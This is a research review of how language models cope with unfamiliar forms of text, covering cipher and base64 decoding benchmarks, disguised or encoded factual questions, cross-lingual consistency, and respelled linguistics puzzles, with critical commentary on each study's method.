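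Written steps are therefore not a reliable record of how a model got its answer. For 55 of the 100 common words, GPT-4 wrote down at least one wrong letter and then gave the right word. A tester who reads the steps to find which stage failed could easily be misled. Prabhakar and colleagues suspect that, at a shift of 13, GPT-4 could also go directly from the encoded word to the plain one. It recovered from wrong steps on 19 of 100 nonsense strings at that shift, but on only one in 100 at a shift of 4.

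The steps did matter, however. When the prompt told GPT-4 to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place, accuracy fell back to about what it was without any steps. But an example with the wrong letters worked about as well as a correct one. GPT-4 seems to have needed the example only to see the format, and to have needed to write out the letters itself to decode the text.

### A model trained to reason

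OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was the first widely used model with extensive training in written reasoning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on a preview version. The preview decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable, a large improvement on GPT-4's 51% and 13%. The probability of the sentence still made a big difference to accuracy.

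The gap between common and rare shifts almost disappeared with o1. On ordinary sentences, it did about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13. It did worse with 12 than with 13 only when the sentences were less probable, which suggests that the ordinary ones had become too easy to reveal a difference.

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but reported how many tokens it used, which gave a useful second measure of difficulty. o1 used far more tokens at a shift of 12 than at 13, even when its accuracy was nearly the same. It also used far more to form an acronym from the second letters of a list of words than from the first letters, although it got 99.9% and 100% of these right. For three other pairs of tasks, the common and rare versions took about the same number of tokens. An unfamiliar task can therefore be harder for a model without causing more mistakes, and measuring accuracy alone won't show this.

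### English and nonsense

The Caesar-cipher benchmark by Musawi and Lu separates familiar shifts from familiar words, because it encodes both English texts and strings of made-up words. There are 25 texts of each kind. GPT-4o, tested at the end of 2024 and free to write out its steps, decoded this share of them perfectly:

| Text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
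| Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The larger shifts hurt GPT-4o only when the text was English. On nonsense, its scores were about equally poor at all three shifts, given that each text counts for four percentage points. Musawi and Lu explain this by suggesting that GPT-4o had memorised how some English words look at a shift of 3, which fits the unusually large gap of 72 points in the first column. But English also had an advantage of 40 and 36 points at the other two shifts, where GPT-4o is much less likely to have memorised words. The general preference for plausible text would explain those advantages, as it did for the common words in Prabhakar's experiment.

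GPT-4o was much worse at encoding than at decoding. It correctly encoded 64% of English texts at a shift of 3 and none at 6 or 9. However, it wrote out its steps only when decoding, so this comparison doesn't show whether encoding itself is harder.

Musawi and Lu also had the models write down a table of letter substitutions before answering. Nearly all of GPT-4o's tables were valid, and every valid one was correct. Yet with this prompt, it got only 2% of its answers right at a shift of 9, across encoding and decoding combined. GPT-4o would have passed a comprehension check that asked only for the table, even though it couldn't reliably apply the substitutions to a whole text in one go. Smaller models from the Llama and Qwen families failed almost everything.

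### Random strings in base64

A test with English text always leaves some doubt about whether a model decoded the message or guessed it. Random strings remove most of that doubt, because no random string is more plausible than another. *Base64Bench*, from 2025, includes many random strings among its 1,700 strings of 34 types, which range from common words and web addresses to passwords and long cryptographic keys. Models had to encode and decode each string without tools and with little or no written reasoning.

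Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 75.9% of answers exactly right, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 73.7% and GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting with 65.8%. Also counting answers at least 95% similar to the correct one raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score to 91.6%, so many of its failures were near misses. These averages would be higher if the test strings included more web addresses and fewer keys. Three other Claude models, which might have done better, are missing because they refused the task or set off safety filters too often.

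The most informative test used random strings of about 130 characters, where the model could not rely on plausible words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet encoded 42% of them and decoded 58% without error. By the same calculation as before, that requires more than 99% accuracy per character.

The model can't have memorised the strings, because there are more than 10²³⁰ possible strings of that length even with only letters and digits. It also can't have relied on memorised words, as the smaller models seem to have done. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, could encode a few common words but not random strings. *Base64Bench* concludes that the larger models have learned something like an algorithm, at least in part.

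That is probably right, but the random strings don't rule out every kind of lookup. Base64 encodes each group of three characters separately. Letters and digits can form 62³, or about 238,000, such groups, and a large model could conceivably have memorised many of them. It would then only have to keep track of where each group starts. Much smaller tables would also work, because each base64 character depends on at most two characters of the original and on its place in the group. It is debatable whether to call decoding with such small tables a lookup or a procedure. Someone who decodes ROT13 correctly every time from a memorised table of 26 letters is also using a lookup.

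Changing the rule would be a better test. A tester could shuffle the 64 characters that base64 uses and put the new table in the prompt. A model that regroups the bits and then uses the table should succeed, while one that relies on memorized results for whole groups of characters should fail. Researchers could instead look for the procedure inside the model.

No model could encode random strings of about 1,700 characters or more, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet decoded only one of 50 private keys of about that length. If its errors were independent, then at its accuracy on the shorter strings it should have decoded such a key perfectly less than once in a thousand attempts. So its errors were probably concentrated in some strings rather than spread evenly.

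### What newer models can read

By 2026, language models could routinely read ROT13. Sweigart (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, sent several models a ROT13 message that asked them to call him Christopher if they understood it. Even the quick versions that don't reason at length could read it. A safety filter stopped the chat with Claude Opus 4.6, so that model's ability wasn't tested. The test was informal and used a single message, written in plain English and encoded with the most familiar shift, so it can't show whether models still read common shifts better than rare ones.

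The performance gap between common and rare ciphers seems to have narrowed but not closed. *All Code, No Thought*, a 2026 conference paper on reasoning in 28 ciphers, found that even frontier models do well in ROT13 but struggle in less familiar ciphers, and that models still do better in ciphers that are more common in training text.

Writing in a cipher can also be much harder than reading it. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) reports that four freely downloadable models, including DeepSeek-R1, were prompted to reason in ROT13 about the capital of Hawaii. None produced legible ROT13, even when the prompt listed the letter substitutions, although Claude 3.5 Haiku could.

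The same errors return with more complicated ciphers. *CipherBank* (2025) has 2,358 decryption problems in nine ciphers, based on realistic private information such as addresses. Models trained to reason did much better than ordinary chat models, but all the models often got names wrong in two of the harder ciphers. These were Vigenère, in which a keyword changes the shift from letter to letter, and a cipher that swaps pairs of characters. If models rely on plausibility, we would expect them to have trouble with names, since the context rarely reveals what somebody is called. In one published failure, a model gave a stock address, "123 Main St, Apt 4B, New York", with a 555 telephone number. As with the Hamlet quotation, the model produced familiar text that fit the context.

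In all these tests of shift ciphers and base64, the model either receives the rule or can recognise a famous one. Codebreaking is a different skill because the solver has to discover the rule. *Rashid* (2026) encoded texts in several languages by swapping letters according to an arbitrary table, then asked a model to identify the language, undo the cipher and translate the text. The model misidentified Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French as English. When it also had word meanings and example translations, it used those instead of trying to undo the cipher. Its translations scored 36 on a scale of overlap with a correct translation, compared with 61 when the text wasn't encoded.

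AI can still be good at cryptography despite these results. The security blog post *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found new weaknesses in HAWK, a modern signature scheme, and in a simplified version of AES, the standard encryption method. That kind of research studies the mathematics of a published scheme and hardly depends on tracking letters without tools. Any model that can run code can also decode a shift cipher with a few lines of Python, as McCoy and colleagues noticed with a version of GPT-4 that could run programs. A model with tools can apply the cipher's rule easily, but it may still have trouble finding the rule.

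### When the rule is hidden in a picture

In November 2026, *Visual Cipher Bench* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues) tested whether models could work out what to do from unexplained drawings. Each of its 40 original puzzles consisted of one to three line drawings. The models worked as agents that could run code and had an hour per puzzle. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, scored highest at 26.7%. Five of the eight models scored below 1%.

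The puzzles come in four types, with ten of each. GPT-6 Astra solved 80% of the puzzles that require folding or rotating shapes. It solved no more than 13.3% of either the logic puzzles or the puzzles that use a known code, such as Morse or Braille. It solved none of the puzzles that require working out a rule from examples.

A model could fail such a puzzle because it misreads the drawing, doesn't find the rule, or can't carry out a long plan. To separate these causes, Hong and colleagues took ten of the puzzles and added a hint that stated the rule without giving away the answer. Accuracy across three models rose from 12.2% to 51.1%. A control hint that described only how to represent the puzzle raised accuracy to just 16.7%. So the models failed mostly because they hadn't found the rule.

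The hint helped most on the puzzles where the rule has to be inferred from examples, raising accuracy from 0% to 85.2%, although the percentages suggest there were only three such puzzles. On the logic puzzles, it raised accuracy only from 3.7% to 22.2%. Many agents planned poorly there and ran out of time trying every combination instead of using the constraints to eliminate some.

Misread drawings are harder to rule out as a cause of the errors. GPT-6 Astra did well on the folding and rotation puzzles, which also depend on reading a drawing accurately, and hints helped even though the drawings stayed the same. But a hint can indicate what to look for as well as what to do, and Hong and colleagues didn't test a version with the drawings described in words. On the puzzles with known codes, stating the rule raised accuracy only from 16.7% to 33.3%, so something else was going wrong there,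 possibly the reading of the symbols.

Successful agents wrote down several possible rules and tested each one against every example in the drawing. Many of the others stopped at the first rule that explained some of the examples. Some gave up on finding a rule and submitted a word that suited the puzzle's theme, sometimes while admitting that the answer was incomplete.

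## Factual questions asked in unfamiliar forms

A model that can decode ROT13 and name the capital of France should be able to name it when the question is written in ROT13. The decoding experiments don't test this, because the models only had to recover or encode a text. A proper test would compare two versions of the same question that differ only in form, and few studies achieve this.

### Disguised trivia

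Ghosh, Borah and colleagues (*ObfusQAte*, 2025) compare a language model to a job candidate who may have memorised answers to the obvious questions, so the interviewers ask them in a roundabout way. The researchers took about 256 questions, mostly from the trivia collection TriviaQA, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash write three disguised versions of each. Seven students then checked and corrected these versions.

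Named-entity indirection replaces names with descriptions. "Who invented the telephone?" becomes a request to name "the ingenious person who gifted us with the ability to converse audibly" over long distances. Distractor indirection also adds tempting wrong answers, such as Thomas Edison and Nikola Tesla, who are mentioned as competitors. Contextual overload adds a lot of background, in this case the electrical innovations of the time and a remark that the invention may have occurred in Europe. Plain questions average 12 tokens, while the three reworded forms average 42, 62 and 116 respectively.

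The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with the question alone and then with a prompt to think step by step. The last two models answered only 100 questions.

| Model | Plain | Indirection | Distractors | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68 → 84 | 46 → 56 | 26 → 32 | 30 → 39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79 → 75 | 37 → 54 | 26 → 38 | 35 → 39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 → 75 | 43 → 41 | 30 → 30 | 33 → 36 |
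| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72 → 79 | 45 → 51 | 32 → 34 | 37 → 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58 → 62 | 32 → 37 | 23 → 26 | 23 → 30 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71 → 82 | 42 → 59 | 28 → 41 | 34 → 42 |
| o3-mini | 70 → 72 | 41 → 45 | 28 → 37 | 32 → 37 |

Every model did far worse on the disguised questions, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had written them. The step-by-step prompt helped less than Ghosh and colleagues claim. They report a gain of 8–12% over a prompt with worked examples, but the average gain on disguised questions in their tables is about 3 percentage points. Compared with asking the question alone, the step-by-step prompt improved scores by about 6.5 points on disguised questions and 5 on plain ones, so most of the benefit was not specific to disguised questions.

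It's also doubtful that this measures written reasoning, because the step-by-step prompt told models to output only the final answer. An ordinary chat model such as GPT-4o has nowhere else to write its intermediate steps. The same prompt also told models to strip away distractors and recover the original question, which is useful advice even without written reasoning.

The bigger problem is that the disguises also change the content of the questions. One version of "What is the capital of Australia?" asks whether the federal city is more populous than one rival or comparable to another. Only "Canberra" counts as correct, even though it doesn't answer that question. Another item asks who wrote *Gentlemen Prefer Blondes*. The correct answer is Anita Loos, but the overloaded version calls Loos a contemporary of the author, which rules her out. This is partly by design, since Gemini was instructed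 to include plausible but incorrect facts in the contextual overload versions.

A person who knew the answer could also fail these questions, because they add false clues and rival inventors. A cipher adds neither, so the question is exactly as hard as before once it is decoded. The large drops in the table therefore show that models are easily misled or confused, but they can't show how much of the drop comes from unfamiliar form.

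### Questions in code

Hardly anyone seems to have published a large paired test of factual questions in ROT13 or base64. Anecdotes, such as the question about Finland's capital in *LLMs Understand Base64*, don't include counts of successes and failures. The closest tests encode part of the question, respell it, or change only its tokens.

In *CryptoX*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) took 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and replaced zero, five or ten random words in each with an emoji code. The prompt supplied the key, so models didn't have to break the code. OpenAI's o1 scored 94% with no words encoded and 91% with ten. GPT-4-Turbo fell from 86% to 69% with five words encoded and 56% with ten. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66% to 32% with five and 27% with ten. Guessing would get about 25%.

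The plain prompts didn't include the key, so some of the first drop may come from the much longer prompt. For the second drop, both sets of prompts included the key, so GPT-4-Turbo's further loss of 13 points must come from the extra encoded words.

GPT-4-Turbo presumably knew the answers to most of these questions, since it had answered them in plain English. Shi and colleagues also let models decode the question in one turn and answer it in the next, and the better models generally did better that way. Combining the two tasks seems to add difficulty beyond that of each task alone. A model's score may also have little to do with its knowledge. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy barely dropped when ten words were encoded, but it fell from 93% to 61% on unencoded questions when the model had to answer with a number from 1 to 4 instead of a letter from A to D.

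In *CyrillicQA*, Thureck and Rüdian (2026) respelled whole questions by sound. They tested GPT-5.2 on 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, in ordinary spelling, in the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA) and in Cyrillic letters. The words remained English, so "Please select the correct solution" became "Плиз салэкт да карэкт салушан". With no room to write out its reasoning, GPT-5.2 got 91.1% right in ordinary spelling, 90.5% in IPA and 82.9% in Cyrillic.

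Each question had only two options, so correct guesses make the loss look smaller than it is. If the model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the accuracy minus one. By this rough estimate, k is about 82% in ordinary spelling, 81% in IPA and 66% in Cyrillic, which means GPT-5.2 lost access to about a fifth of the answers it knew when the spelling was Cyrillic.

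Thureck and Rüdian suggest that models keep separate stores of knowledge for different scripts. A simpler explanation is that the Cyrillic version loses information. For example, the "th" in "myths" becomes "t" or "т", so a reader sometimes has to guess the word. Unusual tokens are a less likely cause, because the IPA text had even shorter tokens than the Cyrillic and did almost no harm. GPT-5.2 may also have seen TruthfulQA in training, in which case it could recognise an answer from a few legible words.

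The cleanest way to change a question's form is to change how its text is split into tokens, which a human reader can't see. A word such as "cat" is normally one token, but a tester can feed it to the model as "c" and "at", or as three letters. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with 20 benchmarks in *Broken Tokens?*. On TriviaQA, splitting the whole question into single characters lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's score from 70% to 66%, Llama-3.1-8B's from 77% to 63%, and OLMo-2-7B's from 70% to 35%. The text was identical, so the whole loss comes from the unfamiliar tokens.

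OLMo's result shows a brittle capability, since the model lost half of its correct answers although the text was the same. Qwen's robustness is perhaps more surprising, because models almost never see such splits in training. Zheng and colleagues found that this robustness appears when developers train a model to follow instructions. Before that stage, models seem to treat the odd tokens as misspellings and imitate them in their replies.

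A model that is robust to unusual tokenization in English may not be in other languages. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) randomly split text into tokens in 27 languages, and three small models lost between 10% and 24% of their scores on average. Scores fell more in languages whose words already take many tokens.

Scrambled letters have had even less attention. Sperduti (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, found that scrambling the inner letters of words did less harm than expected, partly because few English words become indistinguishable. "Form" and "from" do, but context usually shows which is meant. However, he used BERT, an older type of model that fills in missing words, and didn't test its recall of facts.

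### The same fact in another language

Translation is a much better-studied change of form. Researchers can ask for the same fact in many languages and check whether the answers agree. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 60,000 facts in 12 languages, built for this purpose because models trained mostly on English often fail to express in other languages what they can express in English.

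*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) measures consistency as the share of claims a model judges correctly in English that it also judges correctly in another language. If a model is right about 80 claims in English and about 60 of those in Bulgarian, its consistency is 75%, regardless of how it judges in Bulgarian the claims it got wrong in English. Simple agreement between the two languages would instead reward a model for being wrong about the same fact in both. This is the paired design again, with English as the plain form.

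Answers also vary from run to run, so *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled ten free-form answers per fact at each of two levels of randomness, and compared how often each answer came up in different languages. Factual answers changed systematically from one language to another across four models, including Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-20b.

Script seems to have a separate effect. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) found in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* that consistency across languages varies with both language family and script. An earlier study by Ifergan and colleagues, summarised by Thureck and Rüdian, found that about half of what models knew in Cyrillic-script languages was also available in Latin-script languages, but only 10–20% in the opposite direction.

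These results may not apply to ciphers, because the training text contains different facts in different languages. A model may have read about a small Bulgarian town only in Bulgarian. If it fails a question about the town in English, it may never have connected the fact with the town's English name. People don't write local news in ROT13, so a failure on a ROT13 question can't be explained by facts the model read only in ROT13.

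Researchers can reduce this problem by holding the language fixed. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) keeps the question in one language and changes only the script of the two names the model has to match. Serbian is even closer to a cipher, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, which correspond almost one to one. Switching scripts changes the tokens completely but keeps the words and grammar the same. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) uses this to compare a model's internal representations of 30 sentences and their paraphrases. The same design would work well for factual questions, although neither script is as unfamiliar as a cipher, because Serbian readers use both every day.

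### Stored facts that are hard to reach

Recall can also fail in ordinary English. A model might correctly answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band that played its first gig there. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) ask whether such errors mean that the fact is missing from the model (an empty shelf) or stored but inaccessible (a lost key).

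They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked about each in several ways, eight times per question. The grade of a question, g(q), is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones. They then define two properties of a fact:

- A model has *encoded* it if g(q) > 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that supply the original Wikipedia passage up to the missing name.
- A model *knows* it if g(q) > 0.5 on all four of another set of questions, two in the original direction and two reversed, each in a different phrasing.

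GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but frontier models failed to recall 25–33% of facts without written or hidden reasoning. With reasoning, the models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

Models failed most often on obscure facts and reversed questions. They had no such trouble with reversed questions in multiple-choice form, so they could recognise the right answer but not produce it. The encoded MMLU and TruthfulQA tests above also supply the answer options, so a model that passes them has shown that it can recognise the answer, which is easier than recalling it.

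A passage of about a hundred words is a strong hint. Calderon and colleagues tried to choose answers that can't be guessed from the passage, but some of the 95–98% may still reflect inference rather than stored knowledge.

### When a model should admit ignorance

Most factual tests don't measure whether a model can recognize the limits of its knowledge. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mixes 960 answerable questions with 240 that have no supported answer, such as who created a mural in the civic hall of an invented town. A model scores a point for a correct answer to an answerable question, or for saying it doesn't know when there is no supported answer. The three groups of answerable questions are better-known facts, lesser-known facts, and questions with an added complication, such as a suggested wrong answer.

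Of nine models with up to 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), Qwen3.5-9B did best, with an overall score of 57%. It answered 48% of the answerable questions correctly and declined 92% of the unanswerable ones. Qwen3-8B declined all the unanswerable questions, but it also declined 36% of the answerable ones. The twisted questions weren't always harder than those about lesser-known facts. Mistral-Small-3.2 got 47% of the twisted questions right and 29% of the lesser-known facts, perhaps because some of the twisted questions list the possible answers.

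The prompt-format controls in Meng and colleagues' study are its most useful part for judging encoded questions. They gave three of the models the same questions under four prompts. Llama-3-8B scored 28% when told to give only an answer, 35% with the standard prompt, 41% with a version that had many markers around the fields, and 44% with a shorter version of the standard prompt. Switching from the standard to the shorter prompt raised the share of unanswerable questions the model declined from 11% to 73%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 41% to 37%. So the prompt mostly changed how often the model declined to answer, and had much less effect on the facts it could produce.

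Two programs also marked every reply, a strict one and one that accepts small formatting errors. Eight of the nine models got the same overall score from both, so such errors don't explain their results. A cipher test could use the same check to distinguish wrong answers from correct ones that are badly formatted.

Meng and colleagues report a weakness in their unanswerable questions. A simple program that only counts words and letter sequences could rank the questions in an order that separated the unanswerable from the answerable almost perfectly. Models may therefore recognise the style of an invented question without checking whether they know the answer.

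### Letting the model choose the facts

A fixed list of questions can only test knowledge that somebody thought to ask about. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) instead ask a model for every fact it knows about a given subject, as short statements with a subject, a relation and an object. They compare the model's statements with statements and passages from Wikipedia and other web pages. Precision is the share of the model's statements that the sources support, and recall is the share of the reference statements that the model covers.

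None of the 20 models covered more than 35% of the reference statements. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall, at 34.9%, with 64.0% precision. GPT-5.4 had lower recall (26.4%) but higher precision (84.4%), and GPT-5 Nano had still lower recall (8.9%) and higher precision (92.8%).

Low recall here doesn't mean that the model lacks the other facts. Each subject had about 110 reference statements, while Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 23 at its highest reasoning effort and 11 at its lowest. Its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6% with more effort, mainly because it stated more. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, which Giordano and Razniewski take as a sign of deliberate abstention, possibly a result of safety training.

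The required form of the answer also mattered. When GPT-5.4 had to choose its relations from a fixed list based on Schema.org, a standard vocabulary for web data, it covered only 11.7% of the reference statements, compared with more than 20% when it could use its own words. The models also made up facts when given 100 things that don't exist, such as a flying public transport system in Milan. GPT-5.4 did so for 22 of them and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

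### What each method counts as known

These methods can give very different verdicts on the same model, because they set different conditions for knowing a fact.

| Method | A fact counts as known if the model |
|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | answers correctly in at least one wording |
| Ghosh and colleagues | gives the exact expected answer to a particular version |
| *Fair Fact-Checking* | judges it correctly in English and still does in another language |
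| Calderon and colleagues | usually answers all four questions, including the reversed ones |
| Meng and colleagues | answers correctly when it could have declined |
| Giordano and Razniewski | mentions it without a specific question |

Suppose a model names the Boardwalk club when asked where Oasis first played, can't name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig there, and leaves the gig out when asked to list facts about Oasis. Yin and colleagues would place the fact inside the model's knowledge boundary, Calderon and colleagues would classify it as encoded but not known, and Giordano and Razniewski would count it as missing.

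## Reasoning problems with the familiar surface removed

A good logic puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, so a missing fact can't explain a wrong answer. But a model that has seen the same puzzle before, or hundreds like it, may get the right answer without working anything out. To test for this, researchers keep the steps of the solution and change what the problem looks like. A model that works through the steps should do about as well as before. A model whose score drops was presumably relying on something familiar.

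This only follows if the altered problem is no harder than the original. The drop has two parts:

drop = help lost from familiar material + difficulty added by the change

The difference between a model's scores on the original and altered problems combines the effect of losing the familiar surface with the effect of any added difficulty. To estimate the added difficulty, researchers can check whether both versions require the same solution steps, or test people on both.

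### Addition in base 9

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the input and w is a set of background conditions called a world. In ordinary addition, w includes the convention of writing numbers in base 10, so 25 + 38 = 63. In base 9, each column carries at nine instead of ten. Five plus eight is thirteen, or one nine and four ones, so we write 4 and carry 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 64, and a model that answers 63 has added correctly but in base 10.

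A model may fail an altered task because it ignored the instruction or didn't understand it. Wu and colleagues therefore add a comprehension check to each task, with an answer that also differs between the original and altered versions. For base 9, they ask which number follows a given one, such as 20 after 18. If a model gets these right but the additions wrong, it has understood the rule and failed to apply it. They admit that they chose these checks by intuition.

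In one of the 11 tasks, the model writes or runs programs in "ThonPy", which is identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. In others, it judges chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, places chords on a retuned guitar, or reasons from premises that contradict common sense. Most of these changes are not exotic. The programming languages MATLAB and R also count from 1, and many guitarists retune their strings.

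The models, which included GPT-4 and were among the best of 2023, beat chance on the altered version of most tasks but consistently did much worse on it than on the normal version. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had abstract skills to some extent but often also relied on narrow procedures that don't transfer. On this view, a model can be anywhere on a continuum between reasoning and reciting.

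The altered tasks are probably harder than the originals. Addition in base 9 uses the same procedure as in base 10, but most adults remember that five plus eight is written 13 in base 10, and they too would be slower and less accurate in base 9. The drop in performance on base 9 does show that models rely on familiar material, but people also rely on it. Some of the other tasks seem to add a step. In one, the model must name a particular note of a famous melody in an unusual key, and the natural method is to recall the melody in its usual key and then transpose it. In another, the model must write code that draws an object upside down without using the built-in rotation function. A model could know the melody or the object perfectly and still make a mistake in the added step.

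### Puzzles in a respelled language

In a linguistics olympiad, school students work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated words or sentences. They don't need to know any linguistics. But language models have often been trained on a lot of text in the language. GPT-5 can already translate Welsh, so its answers to a Welsh puzzle don't show whether it can deduce the rules from the examples.

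Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *LingOly-TOO* by respelling the languages in 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. They swapped each language's letters according to a fixed table, so the words looked unfamiliar but the grammar stayed the same. They also replaced each language's name with "Language X" and removed cultural clues.

An arbitrary letter cipher would ruin some of the puzzles. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" changes to match the last vowel before it:

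| Vowels | Word | With the suffix |
|---|---|---|
| a, ı | *tat* (taste) | *tatsız* (tasteless) |
| e, i | *ev* (house) | *evsiz* (homeless) |
| o, u | *tuz* (salt) | *tuzsuz* (unsalted) |
| ö, ü | *süt* (milk) | *sütsüz* (without milk) |

The two vowels in each row have similar tongue and lip positions, which a solver can notice. If the new spelling separated them, the rule would seem arbitrary and the puzzle much harder, perhaps impossible. The permitted swaps therefore move whole pairs. Suppose e and i become o and u, while o and u become ö and ü. Ignoring the consonants, *evsiz* becomes *ovsuz* and *tuzsuz* becomes *tüzsüz*, and the suffix still matches the vowel before it.

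Other puzzles need different restrictions. In one about Somali verbs, a t turns into d after any of four consonants pronounced far back in the mouth or throat, so those four can be swapped only with one another. Khouja and colleagues treat combinations such as "sh" as one letter where the language does, and leave unchanged any loanwords that give solvers a clue, such as *bòkòsè* ("box") in a puzzle about Taa, a language of southern Africa. Each puzzle's rules have to be written by someone who understands its solution. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample of the respelled puzzles and confirmed that the same steps still solved them.

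The benchmark has 6,995 sub-questions across the original puzzles and up to six respelled versions of each. Only exact answers count, because the right answer is often a small change to a word already in the puzzle. In Ulwa, a language of Nicaragua, "your iguana" (addressed to several people) is *kahmanama*. Claude Opus 4.1 answered *kahmana*, which is only two letters short but has the wrong form of the possessive in the wrong place. Partial credit would have rewarded the model mostly for copying *kahma*, "iguana", from the question.

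The best score fell from about 59% on the original puzzles to 48% on the respelled ones. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored the 48%, and newer models may well do better. It got 81% on the easiest respelled puzzles and about 31% on the hardest. Writing out its reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on respelled puzzles from 30% to 44%.

Khouja and colleagues also computed a stricter score, which counts only the spelling on which the model did worst. GPT-5's score dropped to 29%, which they take as a sign that its reasoning is brittle. Part of the drop comes from how the score is calculated. If a model's performance varies from one attempt to the next, the worst of six attempts will be below the average even if the spelling makes no difference.

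### Knowing the language or remembering the puzzle

Familiarity could help a model with the original puzzles in two ways. Its training data may have included text in the language, or it may have included the puzzle itself, since the olympiad publishes old puzzles and their solutions online.

To see how far models could get without reasoning, Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the puzzles. GPT-4o got 8% of the original answers right, compared with 2% of the respelled ones. Llama 3.3 70B got 5% and 3%. GPT-4o, for example, correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without seeing the examples. This is good evidence that models can answer correctly without solving the puzzle. The test doesn't measure the whole advantage of knowing a language, because a model that has the examples can also use its knowledge to choose between possible rules.

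They also obtained five puzzles from the 2025 olympiad that had not yet appeared online, so no model could have memorised the solutions. Accuracy still fell when they respelled them:

| Model | Original | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 25% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 9% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 10% | 8% |

Five puzzles are too few to measure the drop accurately, but its cause is probably knowledge of the language, since memory of the puzzle can't explain it here. The drops across the whole benchmark also fit this explanation, because they were largest for some widely spoken languages. Scores fell by 59 percentage points on both a Japanese and a Finnish puzzle, and by 57 on an Italian one. At the two highest levels of difficulty, the drop grew with the number of speakers.

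Unusual tokens are another possible cause, since respelled words split into different chunks. Khouja and colleagues tested this with Aya 23, a multilingual model, by putting dashes between the letters or by making every letter a separate token:

| Tokens | Original | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.7% | 5.0% |
| Dashes between letters | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| One token per letter | 5.3% | 3.5% |

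Neither change improved Aya's score on the respelled puzzles, so the paper concludes that tokens alone don't explain the drop. But the dashes lowered the score on the original puzzles almost to the level of the respelled ones, which nearly eliminated the gap. Aya may need familiar tokens to use what it knows about a language, in which case this test can't separate the effects of knowledge and tokens. All six scores are also so low that small differences between them mean little.

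### The same puzzles given to people

Respelling might simply make a puzzle more confusing. To measure this, Khouja and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 172 people who spoke only English and had a university degree. Each person had up to 45 minutes to solve one of six easy puzzles, in either its original or respelled version. The average score was 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the respelled versions.

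The participants didn't know the languages, so respelling the puzzles took away little knowledge they could have used. English may have helped slightly with the originals, since one puzzle about Umbrian, an ancient language of Italy, included the Latin word *urbs*, which resembles "urban". People with respelled puzzles also tended to spend less time on them, and may have given up sooner because the words looked strange.

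It is hard to say how much of the models' drop this added difficulty explains, partly because Khouja and colleagues report the drop on the same six puzzles as 8.6 points in their main text and 12.8 in their appendix. The human drop is about two thirds of the first figure and a bit under half of the second. They also write that models trained to reason lost about as much as people did, so the added difficulty could account for those models' whole drop on these puzzles.

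The human figure is itself very uncertain. Its standard error is about 3 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to about 12 points. Only half the participants did better than random guessing, which would score 9% on average. The appendix also gives results for each puzzle, and these suggest that people and models had trouble with different things:

| Puzzle | People, original → respelled | Models, original → respelled |
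|---|---|---|
| Warlpiri | 40% → 45% | 47% → 28% |
| Umbrian | 19% → 12% | 30% → 19% |
| Kabyle | 28% → 12% | 24% → 20% |
| Tariana | 7% → 0% | 14% → 4% |
| Ligurian | 23% → 25% | 45% → 17% |
| Amele | 15% → 3% | 8% → 3% |

Models lost the most on Ligurian and Warlpiri, the only two puzzles on which people did slightly better with the new spelling. With about 14 people per version, this could easily be chance. But if respelling confused people and models in the same way, we would expect people to do worse on these two puzzles as well.

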